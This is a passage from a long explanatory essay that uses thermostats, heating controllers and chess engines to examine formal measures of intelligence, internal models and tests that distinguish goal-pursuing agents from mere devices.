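Hibbard's more practical proposal was to write the environments in an ordinary programming language with built-in arithmetic and exclude very short programs. Arithmetic would favour environments that resemble the physical world, where similar actions tend to have similar effects. A minimum length would stop a handful of tiny environments from dominating the score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, likewise thought that a complex reference machine should resemble the real world, so that an agent meets each kind of problem about as often in the test as in life. A thermostat might do fairly well on such a machine, since cold rooms need heating much more often than cooling. Its score would then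 depend partly on what the world is like and what people want from it, whereas Legg and Hutter started with pure mathematics.

### Making the luck cancel out

Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, offer a tidier way to deal with the thermostat's good luck. They let rewards run from −1 to 1, with negative rewards serving as punishments. Every environment then has a mirror image that is identical except that each reward has the opposite sign. They showed how to modify a reference machine so that an environment and its mirror image always have the same weight. Each program begins with an extra bit that determines whether the rewards are reversed.

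On a machine of this kind, any agent that ignores rewards scores exactly 0, because it acts the same way in an environment and in its mirror image, and so loses in one what it gains in the other. Alexander and Hutter gave the example of an agent that repeats one action forever. They did not mention thermostats, but their result also applies to a simple thermostat, which has no input for rewards. If the toy case used rewards of 1 and −1, the reversed room would be the mirror image of the ordinary room, and "off only" the mirror image of "heat only". The uneven weights of 0.4 and 0.1 would still break the symmetry. If each environment had the same weight as its mirror image, the thermostat, the stuck switch and the coin-tosser would all score 0.

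Legg and Veness had already used this idea in a test that a computer can run. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and treated each program as an environment with rewards between −100 and 100. The first bit of each program determined whether its rewards were reversed. Partly to reduce the effect of chance, they ran each program once with the bit on and once with it off. A thermostat in this test would behave the same way both times, so its rewards from the two runs would cancel out, apart from random variation.

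An exercise that Alexander and Hutter left their readers also implies that a thermostat and the same thermostat wired backwards are equally intelligent by this measure, provided the reference machine treats the names of the actions alike. On such a machine, swapping "heat" and "off" throughout an environment never changes the environment's complexity, so swapping them in an agent never changes the agent's score. This holds even without any symmetry between rewards and punishments. The backwards thermostat does badly in real rooms because ordinary rooms outnumber reversed ones, in which "heat" would turn the heating off.

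### Could a thermostat outrank a chess engine?

A thermostat might seem to outrank Deep Blue because its environment is simpler. If the shortest program for a room that needs heating were 30 bits long and the shortest one for chess were 300 (both figures are invented), the room would count about 10^81 times as much as chess, and no amount of skill at chess could make up for that. According to Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, an agent's score depends almost completely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. If chess is one of the more complex ones, Deep Blue's skill at it hardly affects its score.

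But the same calculation shows that the comparison has little to do with either machine's speciality. Deep Blue gets a score in every one of a great many simple environments, so its total depends mainly on how it responds to signals that have nothing to do with chess. If it answers everything except a chess position with the same signal, it behaves in those environments like a switch stuck on "heat". In the toy case it would then score 0.5 to the thermostat's 0.65. Swapping the weights of the ordinary and reversed rooms would lower the thermostat's score to 0.35, and Deep Blue would win. The thermostat could therefore outrank Deep Blue, but only because of how Deep Blue happens to respond to non-chess signals and which labels make for shorter programs.

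Comparing two agents on one scale is also difficult in practice, because both have to face the same environments and so use the same set of signals. A thermostat has two actions, while a chess player needs a separate signal for every possible move. Someone first has to decide which chess move "heating on" stands for, and the formula doesn't specify this.

On a symmetric machine, a thermostat and a coin-tosser both score exactly 0, and so does a chess engine that chooses its moves only from the position on the board and ignores rewards. The engine wins at ordinary chess and is rewarded, but it also keeps winning in the mirror image of chess, where winning is punished and losing is rewarded, so its results cancel out. Legg and Hutter's basic learner can use its rewards to tell which of the two games it is playing.

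Alexander and Hutter suggested that the dependence on the reference machine could be an advantage, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. To measure chess intelligence, one could choose a machine on which chess-related environments are the easiest to program. But their own theorem limits this idea, because an engine that ignores rewards scores 0 on every symmetric machine, including one designed around chess. Winning can raise the engine's score only if the machine gives chess more weight than the version in which losing is rewarded, so the people who choose the machine must already have decided what the engine should be trying to do.

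Another possible repair is to make complex environments count for more, which would narrow the gap between chess and the heated room. Hibbard observed that Occam's razor is a rule for choosing answers, whereas the programs in this measure serve as questions, and longer programs are harder questions. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also wanted complex environments to count for more. Legg and Hutter's partial reply was that a complex environment need not be difficult. An intricate environment could give full reward whatever the agent did, and a thermostat would do perfectly in it. The weights also cannot keep rising with complexity forever, as Hibbard accepted, because an infinite list of environments can share a finite total only if the weights eventually shrink towards zero.

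### Is it a fault to give a thermostat any score at all?

Every policy scores more than 0 on the original measure. As Leike and Hutter pointed out, one of the computable environments always gives the full reward, whatever the agent does, and it has some weight on every reference machine. A thermostat therefore has a positive score, but so does a device that never does anything. A small positive score is not evidence of a small amount of intelligence until we know what an agent acting at random would score. Someone who guesses at random in an exam with four options for each question will get about a quarter of the marks without knowing a quarter of the subject.

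Legg and Hutter wanted a scale that ran from trivial agents to superintelligent ones, so a low score for a thermostat is not a fault in the measure. People who think it absurd to call a thermostat slightly intelligent can still use the formula and subtract a random agent's score from the result.

The more serious complaint is that, near the bottom of the scale, the order of the agents can depend on labels and on the choice of reference machine. The measure is therefore no use for ranking two brands of thermostat, and perhaps no use for ranking a thermostat against a chess engine. Legg and Hutter might not mind, because they meant to measure generality, which neither device has much of, and the measure could still work for more general agents. But people often want to compare narrow systems too. Playing chess as well as Deep Blue does took its designers years of work, and a score that cannot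 distinguish Deep Blue from a thermostat omits a kind of competence that many people would call intelligent.

One might also object that a thermostat only follows a two-line rule, and that this is not intelligence of any degree. Legg and Hutter rejected this kind of objection. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. They answered that if a system does well across a huge range of environments, they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or a table. They took the same view of Searle's Chinese room, holding that understanding matters only if it makes a measurable difference to performance.

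Leike and Hutter showed that a table that lists what AIXI would do for a long enough initial period, and then repeats one action forever, can score almost as highly as AIXI. So the thermostat scores low because its table is very short and has no entries for what to do when heating a cold room turns out to be a mistake, not because the table is fixed.

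## Do learning, an internal model or breadth separate a thermostat from a narrow AI system?

A simple thermostat and Deep Blue both do badly on Legg and Hutter's measure because each does one job and cannot take up another. Yet people readily call a chess program AI, and hardly anyone calls a thermostat AI. If this is more than habit, *narrow AI systems*, which perform one task or a small family of tasks, should have something that thermostats lack. It might be the ability to learn, an internal model of the world, or breadth, meaning the variety of tasks a system can do. We can try these criteria on six systems. Five of them control heating, so any difference among those five must be in how they do it.

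### Six systems

The simple thermostat from the earlier examples turns the heating on at 19 °C and off at 21 °C, and has one bit of memory.

A *proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller* can open a heating valve part of the way. It calculates the opening *u* from the error *e*, the gap between the set point and the room's temperature:

*u* = *K* (*e* + (1/*T*₁) ∫ *e* d*t* + *T*₂ d*e*/d*t*)

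The terms in brackets are the present error, the error accumulated over time and the error's rate of change. An engineer chooses *K*, *T*₁ and *T*₂. Most heating installations leave out the last term because buildings respond too slowly for it to help much, according to *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026).

A *schedule-learning thermostat* records when people turn the dial up and down and builds a timetable from these changes. It then changes its own set point according to the timetable, but it still heats the room by switching the furnace on and off.

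A *planning controller* contains equations for how a building gains and loses heat. It uses them to predict the results of different heating plans, picks the plan that best balances comfort and energy use, carries out the first step and then plans again. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long test of one in an occupied house in Indiana. The controller's equations stayed fixed throughout the test, and after adjusting for the weather, it used 18.1% less energy than a constant set point (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%).

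A *frozen trained controller* learns its policy through reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting itself to collect more reward, and then stops learning. Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, trained one in a simulation of a house in Madrid and ran it in the real house from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Every half-hour it set the temperature of the water from the heat pump and the positions of the underfloor valves. The rooms stayed close to the temperatures the occupants wanted, but the spring sun supplied some of the heat, and the team did not test an ordinary controller in the house for comparison.

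A chess engine searches through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches and plays the move that leads to the best score it can force. In many current engines, the scores come from a neural network that was trained in advance and does not change during play.

### Learning

In 1948 W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics, finished a machine that could change its own feedback connections. His *homeostat* had four linked units, each with a magnet on top that could swing to either side. When one magnet moved, its unit sent signals that pushed the others. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit jumped to another setting, which changed how that unit responded to the signals. The switches kept jumping, more or less at random, until their settings held all four magnets near the centre.

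A second switch would let a thermostat recover from bad wiring. Suppose an electrician has connected the thermostat backwards, so that the furnace comes on at 21 °C and goes off at 19 °C. The second switch swaps the wires whenever the temperature rises above 26 °C or falls below 14 °C. The room gets very hot or very cold once, the wires swap, and the thermostat works from then on. Its behaviour has changed in response to a bad result, without anyone specifying which wiring was right. If that is learning, a thermostat needs only one extra switch to learn.

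A PID controller also adjusts to experience in a small way. Suppose that on a freezing day the valve must stay 60% open to hold the room at 20 °C. Once the room reaches 20 °C, the present error is zero, so the accumulated error is what keeps the valve open. That error grew while the room was too cold, until the heating matched the heat loss. Accumulated error can also make the controller perform worse. In a simulation by Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues, the heating was off for eight hours overnight while the controller kept adding up the error. After the restart, it held the valve fully open, and the room overshot its set point by more than 6 °C.

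The PID controller, the schedule-learning thermostat and the software that trains a neural network all run a fixed program that changes stored numbers. In the thermostat, these are the times and temperatures in its timetable. The controller's fixed rule therefore doesn't by itself show that it isn't learning. The systems differ in degree, according to how much of their later behaviour the stored numbers control and for how long. The PID controller's number affects one valve and soon changes again, while a timetable can control the heating for months.

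The AI researcher François Chollet made learning central in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how hard it is to generalise from that experience. He treated skill as only the output of intelligence. A system with enough built-in knowledge or training can become highly skilled at many tasks and still generalise very poorly.

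On this view a simple thermostat gets no credit for its reliability, because engineers supplied all of its skill. A schedule-learning thermostat gets a little credit, though it needs few examples only because its designers specified what kind of pattern to look for. The Madrid controller needed 200 training runs in a detailed simulation. Credit for the skill acquired in those runs seems to belong to the training software, since the frozen policy acquires no new skill.

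Like a thermostat, then, the Madrid controller learned nothing during its two weeks in the house. People had to adjust for differences between the house and the simulation. Two of the readings used in training were unavailable in the house, so the team retrained its controllers without them. The simulation had also left out the damp air that spread when someone showered and left the bathroom door open, so the team had to add it.

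One good defence of the controller draws on *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026), which distinguishes the useful structure a system already has from the rate at which it is gaining more. A system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency at present, but "not zero intelligence". We judge people the same way. A chess master who could no longer form new memories might still play very well, and we wouldn't class her with thermostats. Similarly, *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) treats efficiency in acquiring skill as one manifestation of intelligence but expresses doubt that the ordinary notion reduces to it.

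But if acquired structure counts, it is hard to see why its origin should matter. If an engineer typed the Madrid controller's numbers into a blank computer by hand, the two machines would be identical from then on, and it would be odd to call only one of them intelligent because of its history. Dretske would have accepted a similar result for belief, since he denied beliefs to anything that had not learned. If the origin of the structure doesn't matter, a simple thermostat has some too, though very little.

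A criterion of learning while in use would group the planning controller, the frozen controller and the chess engine with the simple thermostat. The schedule-learning thermostat is the only one of the six systems that clearly meets it, and few people would consider that thermostat the most intelligent. Learning in use may also make no detectable difference to performance. Mulayim and colleagues also tested a controller that kept adapting for a month in the same Indiana house. It saved 20.9%, but the confidence interval, from 2.6% to 38.3%, is too wide to distinguish its savings from the fixed planner's. The occupants reported discomfort three times.

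### An internal model

Perhaps the difference is whether a system contains a model of what it controls. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, offered a proof that every good controller must contain one, which would include thermostats.

They wrote *S* for the events in the system, *R* for what the regulator does and *Z* for the outcomes, which depend on both. They counted regulation as successful if the outcomes vary as little as possible. The measure of variation is the *entropy* of the outcomes:

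*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Here *p*(*z*) is the proportion of the time that outcome *z* occurs. The theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators always responds to the same event in the same way, so a mapping from *S* to *R* describes what it does. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a regulator responds to one event in two ways, which lead to different outcomes.
2. It could use one of those responses more often and the other less, so as to make the commoner of the two outcomes commoner still. This would lower the entropy.
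3. The regulator was therefore not one of the most successful. In those that are, all the responses to any one event must lead to the same outcome.
4. The regulator can then drop all but one of its responses to each event without changing the outcomes. What remains is a mapping.

In the theorem, "model" means only that mapping. For a thermostat, the mapping could be to turn the heat on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. To see how little this requires, suppose the room is cold half the time and warm half the time, and we classify outcomes only as comfortable or uncomfortable.

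| Regulator | Outcome | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Heats when cold, off when warm | Always comfortable | 0 bits |
| The same device wired backwards | Always uncomfortable | 0 bits |
| Always heats | Comfortable half the time | 1 bit |
| Tosses a coin | Comfortable half the time | 1 bit |

The backwards thermostat regulates as successfully as the correct one, because entropy measures how constant the outcomes are, not whether anyone would want them. It is also just as much a model.

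Conant and Ashby acknowledged that "model" is a loose word. They started with a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral and moved by small changes to a subway map that preserves only the connections, without finding a natural boundary between models and other things. They also conceded that some equally successful regulators are not models, and called those unnecessarily complex. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* that the theorem therefore does not establish the claim in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper.

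Others have criticised the theorem more severely. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the mapping could assign the same action to every state, so a heater jammed on might count as a model of a room that always needs heat. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) adds that the theorem's premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) grants that a thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature in the relevant sense, but remarks that no one concludes from this that the thermostat is conscious.

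Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem to replace it. If a system keeps things within acceptable limits, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them when its sensor readings change. One of their examples is a thermostat that holds a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. The beliefs may be trivial, and they depend partly on the observer's choices, but the patterns that make the interpretation possible are real. This test is easy enough that all six systems could pass it.

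We need a stricter sense of *internal model* to separate any of these systems. In this sense, an internal model is a structure inside a system from which one can compute the effects of the system's possible actions. The planning controller has one, because we can use its equations to compute the temperature after two hours of heating. The chess engine has one too, because its rules determine the position that follows from any move. Nothing in a simple thermostat or a PID controller gives the temperature after an hour of heating. The schedule-learning thermostat predicts when people will want warmth, but not what effect the furnace will have.

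The frozen controller is harder to classify, because nobody gave it a model but training might have produced one. Manjavacas and colleagues analysed which readings influenced its decisions in the simulation. Indoor temperature, humidity and the time mattered most, and direct sunlight mattered more than outdoor temperature. A controller that responds to sunlight can act before the room overheats. Conant and Ashby ranked such anticipation above correcting errors after they occur, which they called primitive. But a rule such as "close the valves when it is sunny" would also anticipate the heat without containing a model.

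Richens and colleagues proved that some agents must contain a model, whether or not anyone built one in. They made these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can always observe which state it is in.
- The agent has at least two actions. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading from one state to another, and some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other.
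- The agent accepts goals as an input, including sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, where *n* is greater than 1.
- On every such goal, its chance of success is at least (1 − *δ*) times that of the best possible agent.

Let *P* be the probability that a certain action leads from one state to another. Someone who sees only how the agent behaves when given different goals can then estimate *P* with an error of at most

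√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)))

If *P* is 0.8 and *δ* is 0.1, the error is at most 0.19 for sequences of 11 sub-goals and 0.06 for sequences of 101. An agent that can complete longer sequences of goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its environment.

The proof has the agent choose between bets. Suppose we don't know how often turning on the heating at 19 °C warms the room to 20 °C within ten minutes. We tell the agent to try this 100 times and to aim for either at most *r* successes or more than *r*. We repeat this for different values of *r*. When *r* is small, a perfect agent aims for more than *r*. It switches to aiming for at most *r* when *r* reaches the median number of successes, so if it switches at 80, the probability of success is about 0.8.

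Richens and colleagues also tested a version of their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which breaks the last assumption. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, and the error shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

The theorem doesn't apply to a simple thermostat because no one can give it a sequence of goals. A user can set a temperature but can't tell the thermostat to warm the room, let it cool to 15 °C and then warm it again. Richens and colleagues proved separately that an agent can be perfect at goals that concern only the next step even if its behaviour reveals nothing about the probabilities. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best, so it will heat a cold room whether heating works 60% or 99% of the time.

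In the earlier examples, the furnace warmed the room only half as fast once the weather turned colder, but the thermostat kept following the same rule. So nobody could work out from the rule how fast the room warms.

The theorem shows that the information is present in the agent's policy, but not that the agent plans with it. It also assumes that the agent can observe everything, a restriction that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to remove. The theorem does not settle whether the Madrid controller has a model, because the controller pursues one fixed mixture of comfort and economy and cannot accept a series of other goals. The chess engine falls outside the theorem for the same reason, though we know it has a model because programmers wrote the rules of chess into it.

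In the stricter sense, the planning controller and the chess engine have an internal model, while the simple thermostat, the PID controller and the schedule-learning thermostat do not. It is unclear whether the frozen controller has one. Having a model at all looks like a difference in kind, but a model can be very simple, as with the forecasting thermostat in the discussion of Dennett, which needed only a formula for heat loss. Models also differ by degree in how accurate they are and how far ahead they predict. This division depends heavily on using the strict sense, since *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" remains ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

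### Breadth

Breadth would distinguish narrow systems from general ones better than it would distinguish thermostats from narrow systems, because a narrow system by definition does few things. A thermostat might still do one thing and a chess engine several, but checking this would require counting what each one does.

How broad a system is depends on how we count tasks. Chess could be one task, or openings and endgames could be separate ones. Similarly, the Madrid controller could have the single task of heating a house, or several tasks, such as heating each room and saving electricity. If we instead counted the jobs a device can do after people adjust it, the PID controller would probably be the broadest, because industry uses it more widely than any other kind of controller. Dennett, though, took this sort of versatility as a sign that a mechanism's states are not about any particular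 job.

If we instead count the houses in which a system works without anyone redesigning it, the simple thermostat does very well, because an installer can put the same model in almost any house with a suitable furnace. For the Madrid controller, the team first built a simulation of one particular house. Mulayim and colleagues estimated that moving their planning controller to another house would take about nine days of work.

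Manjavacas and colleagues found that a controller trained on a simpler simulated house coped with versions of the house that it had not been trained on, with worse walls and windows. On average, the temperature strayed from the comfort limits by about 0.1 °C in most versions and about 0.5 °C in the worst, and the controller used more energy. This is a success, but a simple thermostat also copes with a draughty house by running the furnace for longer.

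Formal measures of intelligence still depend on choices. Legg and Hutter's depends on the reference machine, and Chollet's definition refers to a "scope of tasks" that someone has to specify. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that Chollet's approach risks measuring aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence in humans* (2022), which adopts his definition, treats general intelligence as a scale of generality. No particular number of tasks makes a system broad, but on any ordinary count the other five systems are all near the thermostat's end of the scale.

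### Is there a line at all?

| System | Does it learn in use? | Does it have an internal model? | Can it do many unlike tasks unaided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple thermostat | No | No | No |
| PID controller | Barely: one stored number adjusts | No | No, though engineers can adapt it to many |
| Schedule-learning thermostat | Yes, within a timetable | No | No |
| Planning controller (Indiana) | No | Yes, an approximate one | No |
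| Frozen trained controller (Madrid) | No | Unknown | No |
| Chess engine | Usually not | Yes: the rules of chess | No |

None of the columns separates thermostats from AI systems. A sceptic can add that where a column does divide the systems, a small change is enough to move a thermostat to the other group, since a second switch gives it some learning and one formula gives it a model.

The sceptic can also borrow Block's idea of a machine that looks up every reply in a table. A table of what the planning controller would do for every combination of readings and forecasts would produce exactly the same behaviour without any equations. It would work like a simple thermostat with a longer list of responses. If the table is only a big thermostat, it is hard to say what the planner does that a thermostat doesn't, except handle more cases.

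This shows that no sharp boundary follows from behaviour alone, but a boundary need not be arbitrary, because differences of degree can be principled. For example, chemists can measure how much more acidic sulphuric acid is than vinegar without first deciding which liquids to call dangerous, and the measurement helps predict how each will react with zinc. A difference between controllers is principled in the same way if we can measure it independently and it explains something else about them.

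An internal model passes this test better than learning or breadth does. Richens and colleagues proved a bound that relates how much an agent's behaviour reveals about its environment to two measurable quantities, the length of the goal sequences it can manage and how often it fails. The sceptic's list would also be too large to store. If the planner uses 24 hourly temperature forecasts and each can take ten values, the list needs 10^24 rows before including the indoor temperature, while the equations might fit on a page. For a simple thermostat, a list of what to do is as short as any other description of the device.

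The planner's equations for the house can also be reused when the goal changes. If the electricity company starts charging less after midnight, an engineer can enter the new prices and keep the same equations. A simple thermostat contains nothing that would help with the new goal. The Madrid controller, which learned one balance between comfort and energy, would probably need retraining.

By this standard the frozen controller may be closer to the thermostat than to the planner, though people don't usually apply the term "AI" that way. Reinforcement learning belongs to AI, while planning controllers like the Indiana one come from control engineering. Mulayim and colleagues call the boundary between planning controllers and learning controllers that use a model "blurry", because either kind may learn its equations from data and keep updating them. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues quote a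 complaint that the two research communities work on the same problem in radically different notation. Whether a heating controller counts as AI can therefore depend on which community designed it.

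## Can a formal test tell an agent or a believer from a mere device?

The habits of a research community are a poor guide to which machines pursue goals or believe things, so several groups have looked for a formal test that applies equally to a thermostat, a robot or a person. Legg and Hutter call anything that exchanges signals with its surroundings an agent. Here, *agent* means only something that pursues goals, and *device* means something that only responds to its inputs.

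### Comparing two descriptions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation. An observer records what goes into a system and what comes out, and tries to predict the outputs in two ways. A device description states which output follows which input. An agent description states what the system is trying to achieve, and predicts that it will usually do whatever best achieves it. If the observer starts out thinking the two equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

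P(agent | record) = *A* / (*A* + *D*)

*A* is the weighted average of the probabilities that the agent descriptions give to the outputs that occurred, and *D* is the same average for the device descriptions. In the most general version, a description ℓ bits long has weight 2^(−ℓ), so descriptions that are both accurate and short contribute most.

If a 10-bit rule and a 30-bit goal both predict a thermostat perfectly, and we ignore all other descriptions, the odds are 2^(−10) to 2^(−30), or 2^20 to 1 (about a million to one), in favour of "device". If a robot's path through a maze needs a 200-bit rule but only a 40-bit goal ("get to the exit"), the odds are 2^160 to 1 in favour of "agent".

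These lengths are invented, and Orseau and colleagues would probably dispute the ones for the thermostat. They place the thermostat on "the knife edge" because the rule "start heating if the temperature is below the command" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the command". If so, the odds are close to even.

However, their thermostat has no dead band, and a dead band makes the test favour "device". An agent that wanted the room as close as possible to 20 °C would heat it whenever it was colder than that and stop whenever it was warmer. In the half-hour cycle tabulated near the beginning, the simple thermostat does so for only 15 of the 30 minutes, because it stays off while the room cools from 20 °C to 19 °C and stays on while the room warms from 20 °C to 21 °C. This goal predicts its behaviour no better than a coin toss would, whereas the rule predicts it perfectly.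 The goal of keeping the room between 19 °C and 21 °C with as few switches as possible does fit, but it is no shorter than the rule.

Watching for longer would not help choose between the rule and this better goal. Orseau and colleagues pointed out that an observer's initial bias soon fades as evidence builds up, but that happens only if the descriptions lead to different predictions.

They tried a simpler version of the test on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device's move could depend only on what was in the next cell and on its last move, which still allows more than 10^14 rules. An agent was trying to reach one of the balloons and made mistakes at some rate. The table converts several of their results into odds.

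| Path | Favoured description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 100,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then to another | Agent | 7 × 10^14 to 1 |
| 100 random moves | Device | 12 to 1 |

The change of balloons counts as an agent's behaviour only because the researchers let agents switch goals. Without that allowance, the device description predicted the path better than the agent description did. The calculation also has no third option for the random path, which neither description predicted well.

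The triangle also followed the walls, turning whenever it met one. The test strongly favoured "device", even though it is easy to describe the triangle as wanting to avoid walls. This result is the most relevant to the thermostat, which also has a very short rule and is just as easy to describe as having a goal.

The maze robot's enormous odds also depend on an assumption about how the device description is written. It could instead consist of a general planning program followed by the 40-bit goal. If the planner takes 100 bits, the description takes 140 bits instead of 200, and the odds in favour of "agent" fall from 2^160 to 2^100. Orseau and colleagues recognised that, with these weights, describing an agent as a device never adds more than the length of such a planner. They suggested also penalising descriptions that take a long time to run. But then almost everything might look like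 an agent, because the planning in agent descriptions isn't penalised. To compensate, they proposed doubling the penalty for the length of the goal.

The test can classify a system as an agent even if it does no planning. For example, Orseau and colleagues discuss the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. This network can play well just by responding to the position on the board. Its description as an agent, "it wants to win at Go", is much shorter than its description as a device, which takes a huge list of numbers.

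### What if the furnace cooled the room?

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) objected that comparing descriptions does not work when a system has only a few possible behaviours, because no goal can be much shorter than an already tiny rule. A simple thermostat, with its two outputs, is such a system. They also objected that the comparison covers only what a system actually does, so if a rock happened to be exactly the right size to block a pipe, an observer could mistake it for something trying to stop the water.

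Under one definition, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock in a pipe does not qualify, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their example of an agent is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Because of ice, the mouse goes the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. If it tries to go right, it gets the cheese with probability

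0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the mouse tries to go left, its probability of getting the cheese is 0.3. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has had time to learn this will try to go left. It changes its policy because its actions now have different effects on its chance of getting the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues applied the idea to a thermostat whose heater starts to cool the room. In the running example, the thermostat turns on the furnace at 19 °C. The room then never warms to 21 °C, so the furnace runs indefinitely. The thermostat keeps following the same rule, so it is not an agent.

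If the thermostat's designers had known that the furnace would cool the room, they would probably have wired the switch the other way round. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. They thought simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

The designer passes the test by herself, since she would change her design if the heating signal had a different effect. Kenton and colleagues argue that the designer and thermostat together are also an agent, which is reasonable if we want to know whether the signal serves somebody's aim. But the same reasoning applies to the rock if a plumber chose it to block the pipe, since he would have chosen a bigger one for a wider pipe. Once we include the creation process, any well-chosen tool is part of an agent, so the test no longer distinguishes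 thermostats from other tools.

A thermostat with one extra switch is harder to classify. Suppose the switch swaps the thermostat's wires whenever the room gets hotter than 26 °C or colder than 14 °C, as in the self-correcting model in the discussion of learning. If the furnace now cools instead of heating, then on a hot day the room warms past 26 °C and the wires swap. From then on, the thermostat cools the room whenever the temperature reaches 21 °C. It has adapted its policy, so it appears to be an agent by the informal definition.

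Kenton and colleagues' full procedure also checks whether a system's policy still responds to changes in its surroundings after the experimenter disconnects its actions from their effects. A mouse whose steps lead nowhere has no reason to step differently when its surroundings change. But a heatwave would make the thermostat swap its wires even if it weren't connected to the furnace. On a strict reading the thermostat fails, because it responds to the temperature and not to what its actions achieve.

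The test also excludes most systems that stop learning after training. Kenton and colleagues counted the training process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces. By that standard, AlphaGo's policy network is no more an agent than the thermostat is, although Orseau and colleagues thought the network strongly invited the intentional stance.

### Measuring the evidence for a goal

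MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a number. They measured how much better one can predict a system's actions by supposing that it pursues a given goal than by supposing that it acts at random. For a single decision among *n* actions, the score is

max E[log π′(action | observation) − log(1/*n*)]

Here π′ is a model of how something pursuing the goal would act, and E is the average over what the system actually does. The goal alone doesn't determine π′, because the system may pursue it well or badly. For each possible level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore took the most random policy that achieves it. The score uses whichever of these policies predicts the system best. For a series of decisions, the score is the sum of the terms.

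They gave the example of a mouse that can see whether its cheese is to the left or the right. The mouse scores 0.19 if it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time and 0.69 if it always does. The highest possible score for one choice between two actions is the natural logarithm of 2, which is about 0.69.

The simple thermostat gets the same maximum score in a comparable set-up. In this set-up the thermostat has no dead band, the room is equally likely to be cold or hot, and comfort requires heating only when it is cold. The thermostat always takes the right action, so it scores 0.69 for the goal of comfort. A switch stuck on "heat" is right only half the time and scores 0.

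MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect, so the thermostat's score also falls to 0 if someone cuts its wires to the furnace. McCarthy wanted to say that such a thermostat still *knows* that the room is cold. He could consistently accept the score, since it measures goal pursuit, not knowledge.

The thermostat with the reversed furnace still scores 0.69, although it now makes the room uncomfortable every time. MacDermott and colleagues accepted this result because consistent failure is as unlikely to be an accident as consistent success. They also mentioned the option of making the score negative whenever a system does worse than chance, which would give this thermostat −0.69.

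Orseau and colleagues compare how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour with how well the best available rule predicts it, whereas MacDermott and colleagues compare the goal only with random behaviour. So a two-line rule that predicts the thermostat perfectly doesn't lower the thermostat's score on MacDermott and colleagues' test.

An easy task does lower the score. If the room stays comfortable three-quarters of the time whatever the heating does, the thermostat's score drops to about 0.17, because only the remaining quarter provides evidence. MacDermott and colleagues found the same effect in a simulated grid where an agent had to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the best policy's score for reaching it fell. When they instead let an algorithm look for a goal that fitted the behaviour, the score stayed high, because the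 policy always headed for the nearest squares, as if it had a narrower goal.

The maximum possible score rises with the number of decisions. A thermostat that chooses between "on" and "off" every minute for a day could score up to 998, while a chess player who chooses among 30 legal moves 40 times could score at most 136. MacDermott and colleagues interpreted the score as an amount of evidence, not as a ranking of how purposeful the two are, which would be absurd. A day of watching a thermostat can provide a lot of evidence.

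The score also depends heavily on which possible target the observer chooses. MacDermott and colleagues pointed out that any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions can count as the target. By this measure, a heater stuck on is perfectly goal-directed towards heating. A system can also get a low score because the observer didn't measure what it was aiming at.

### Reading a machine's states as beliefs

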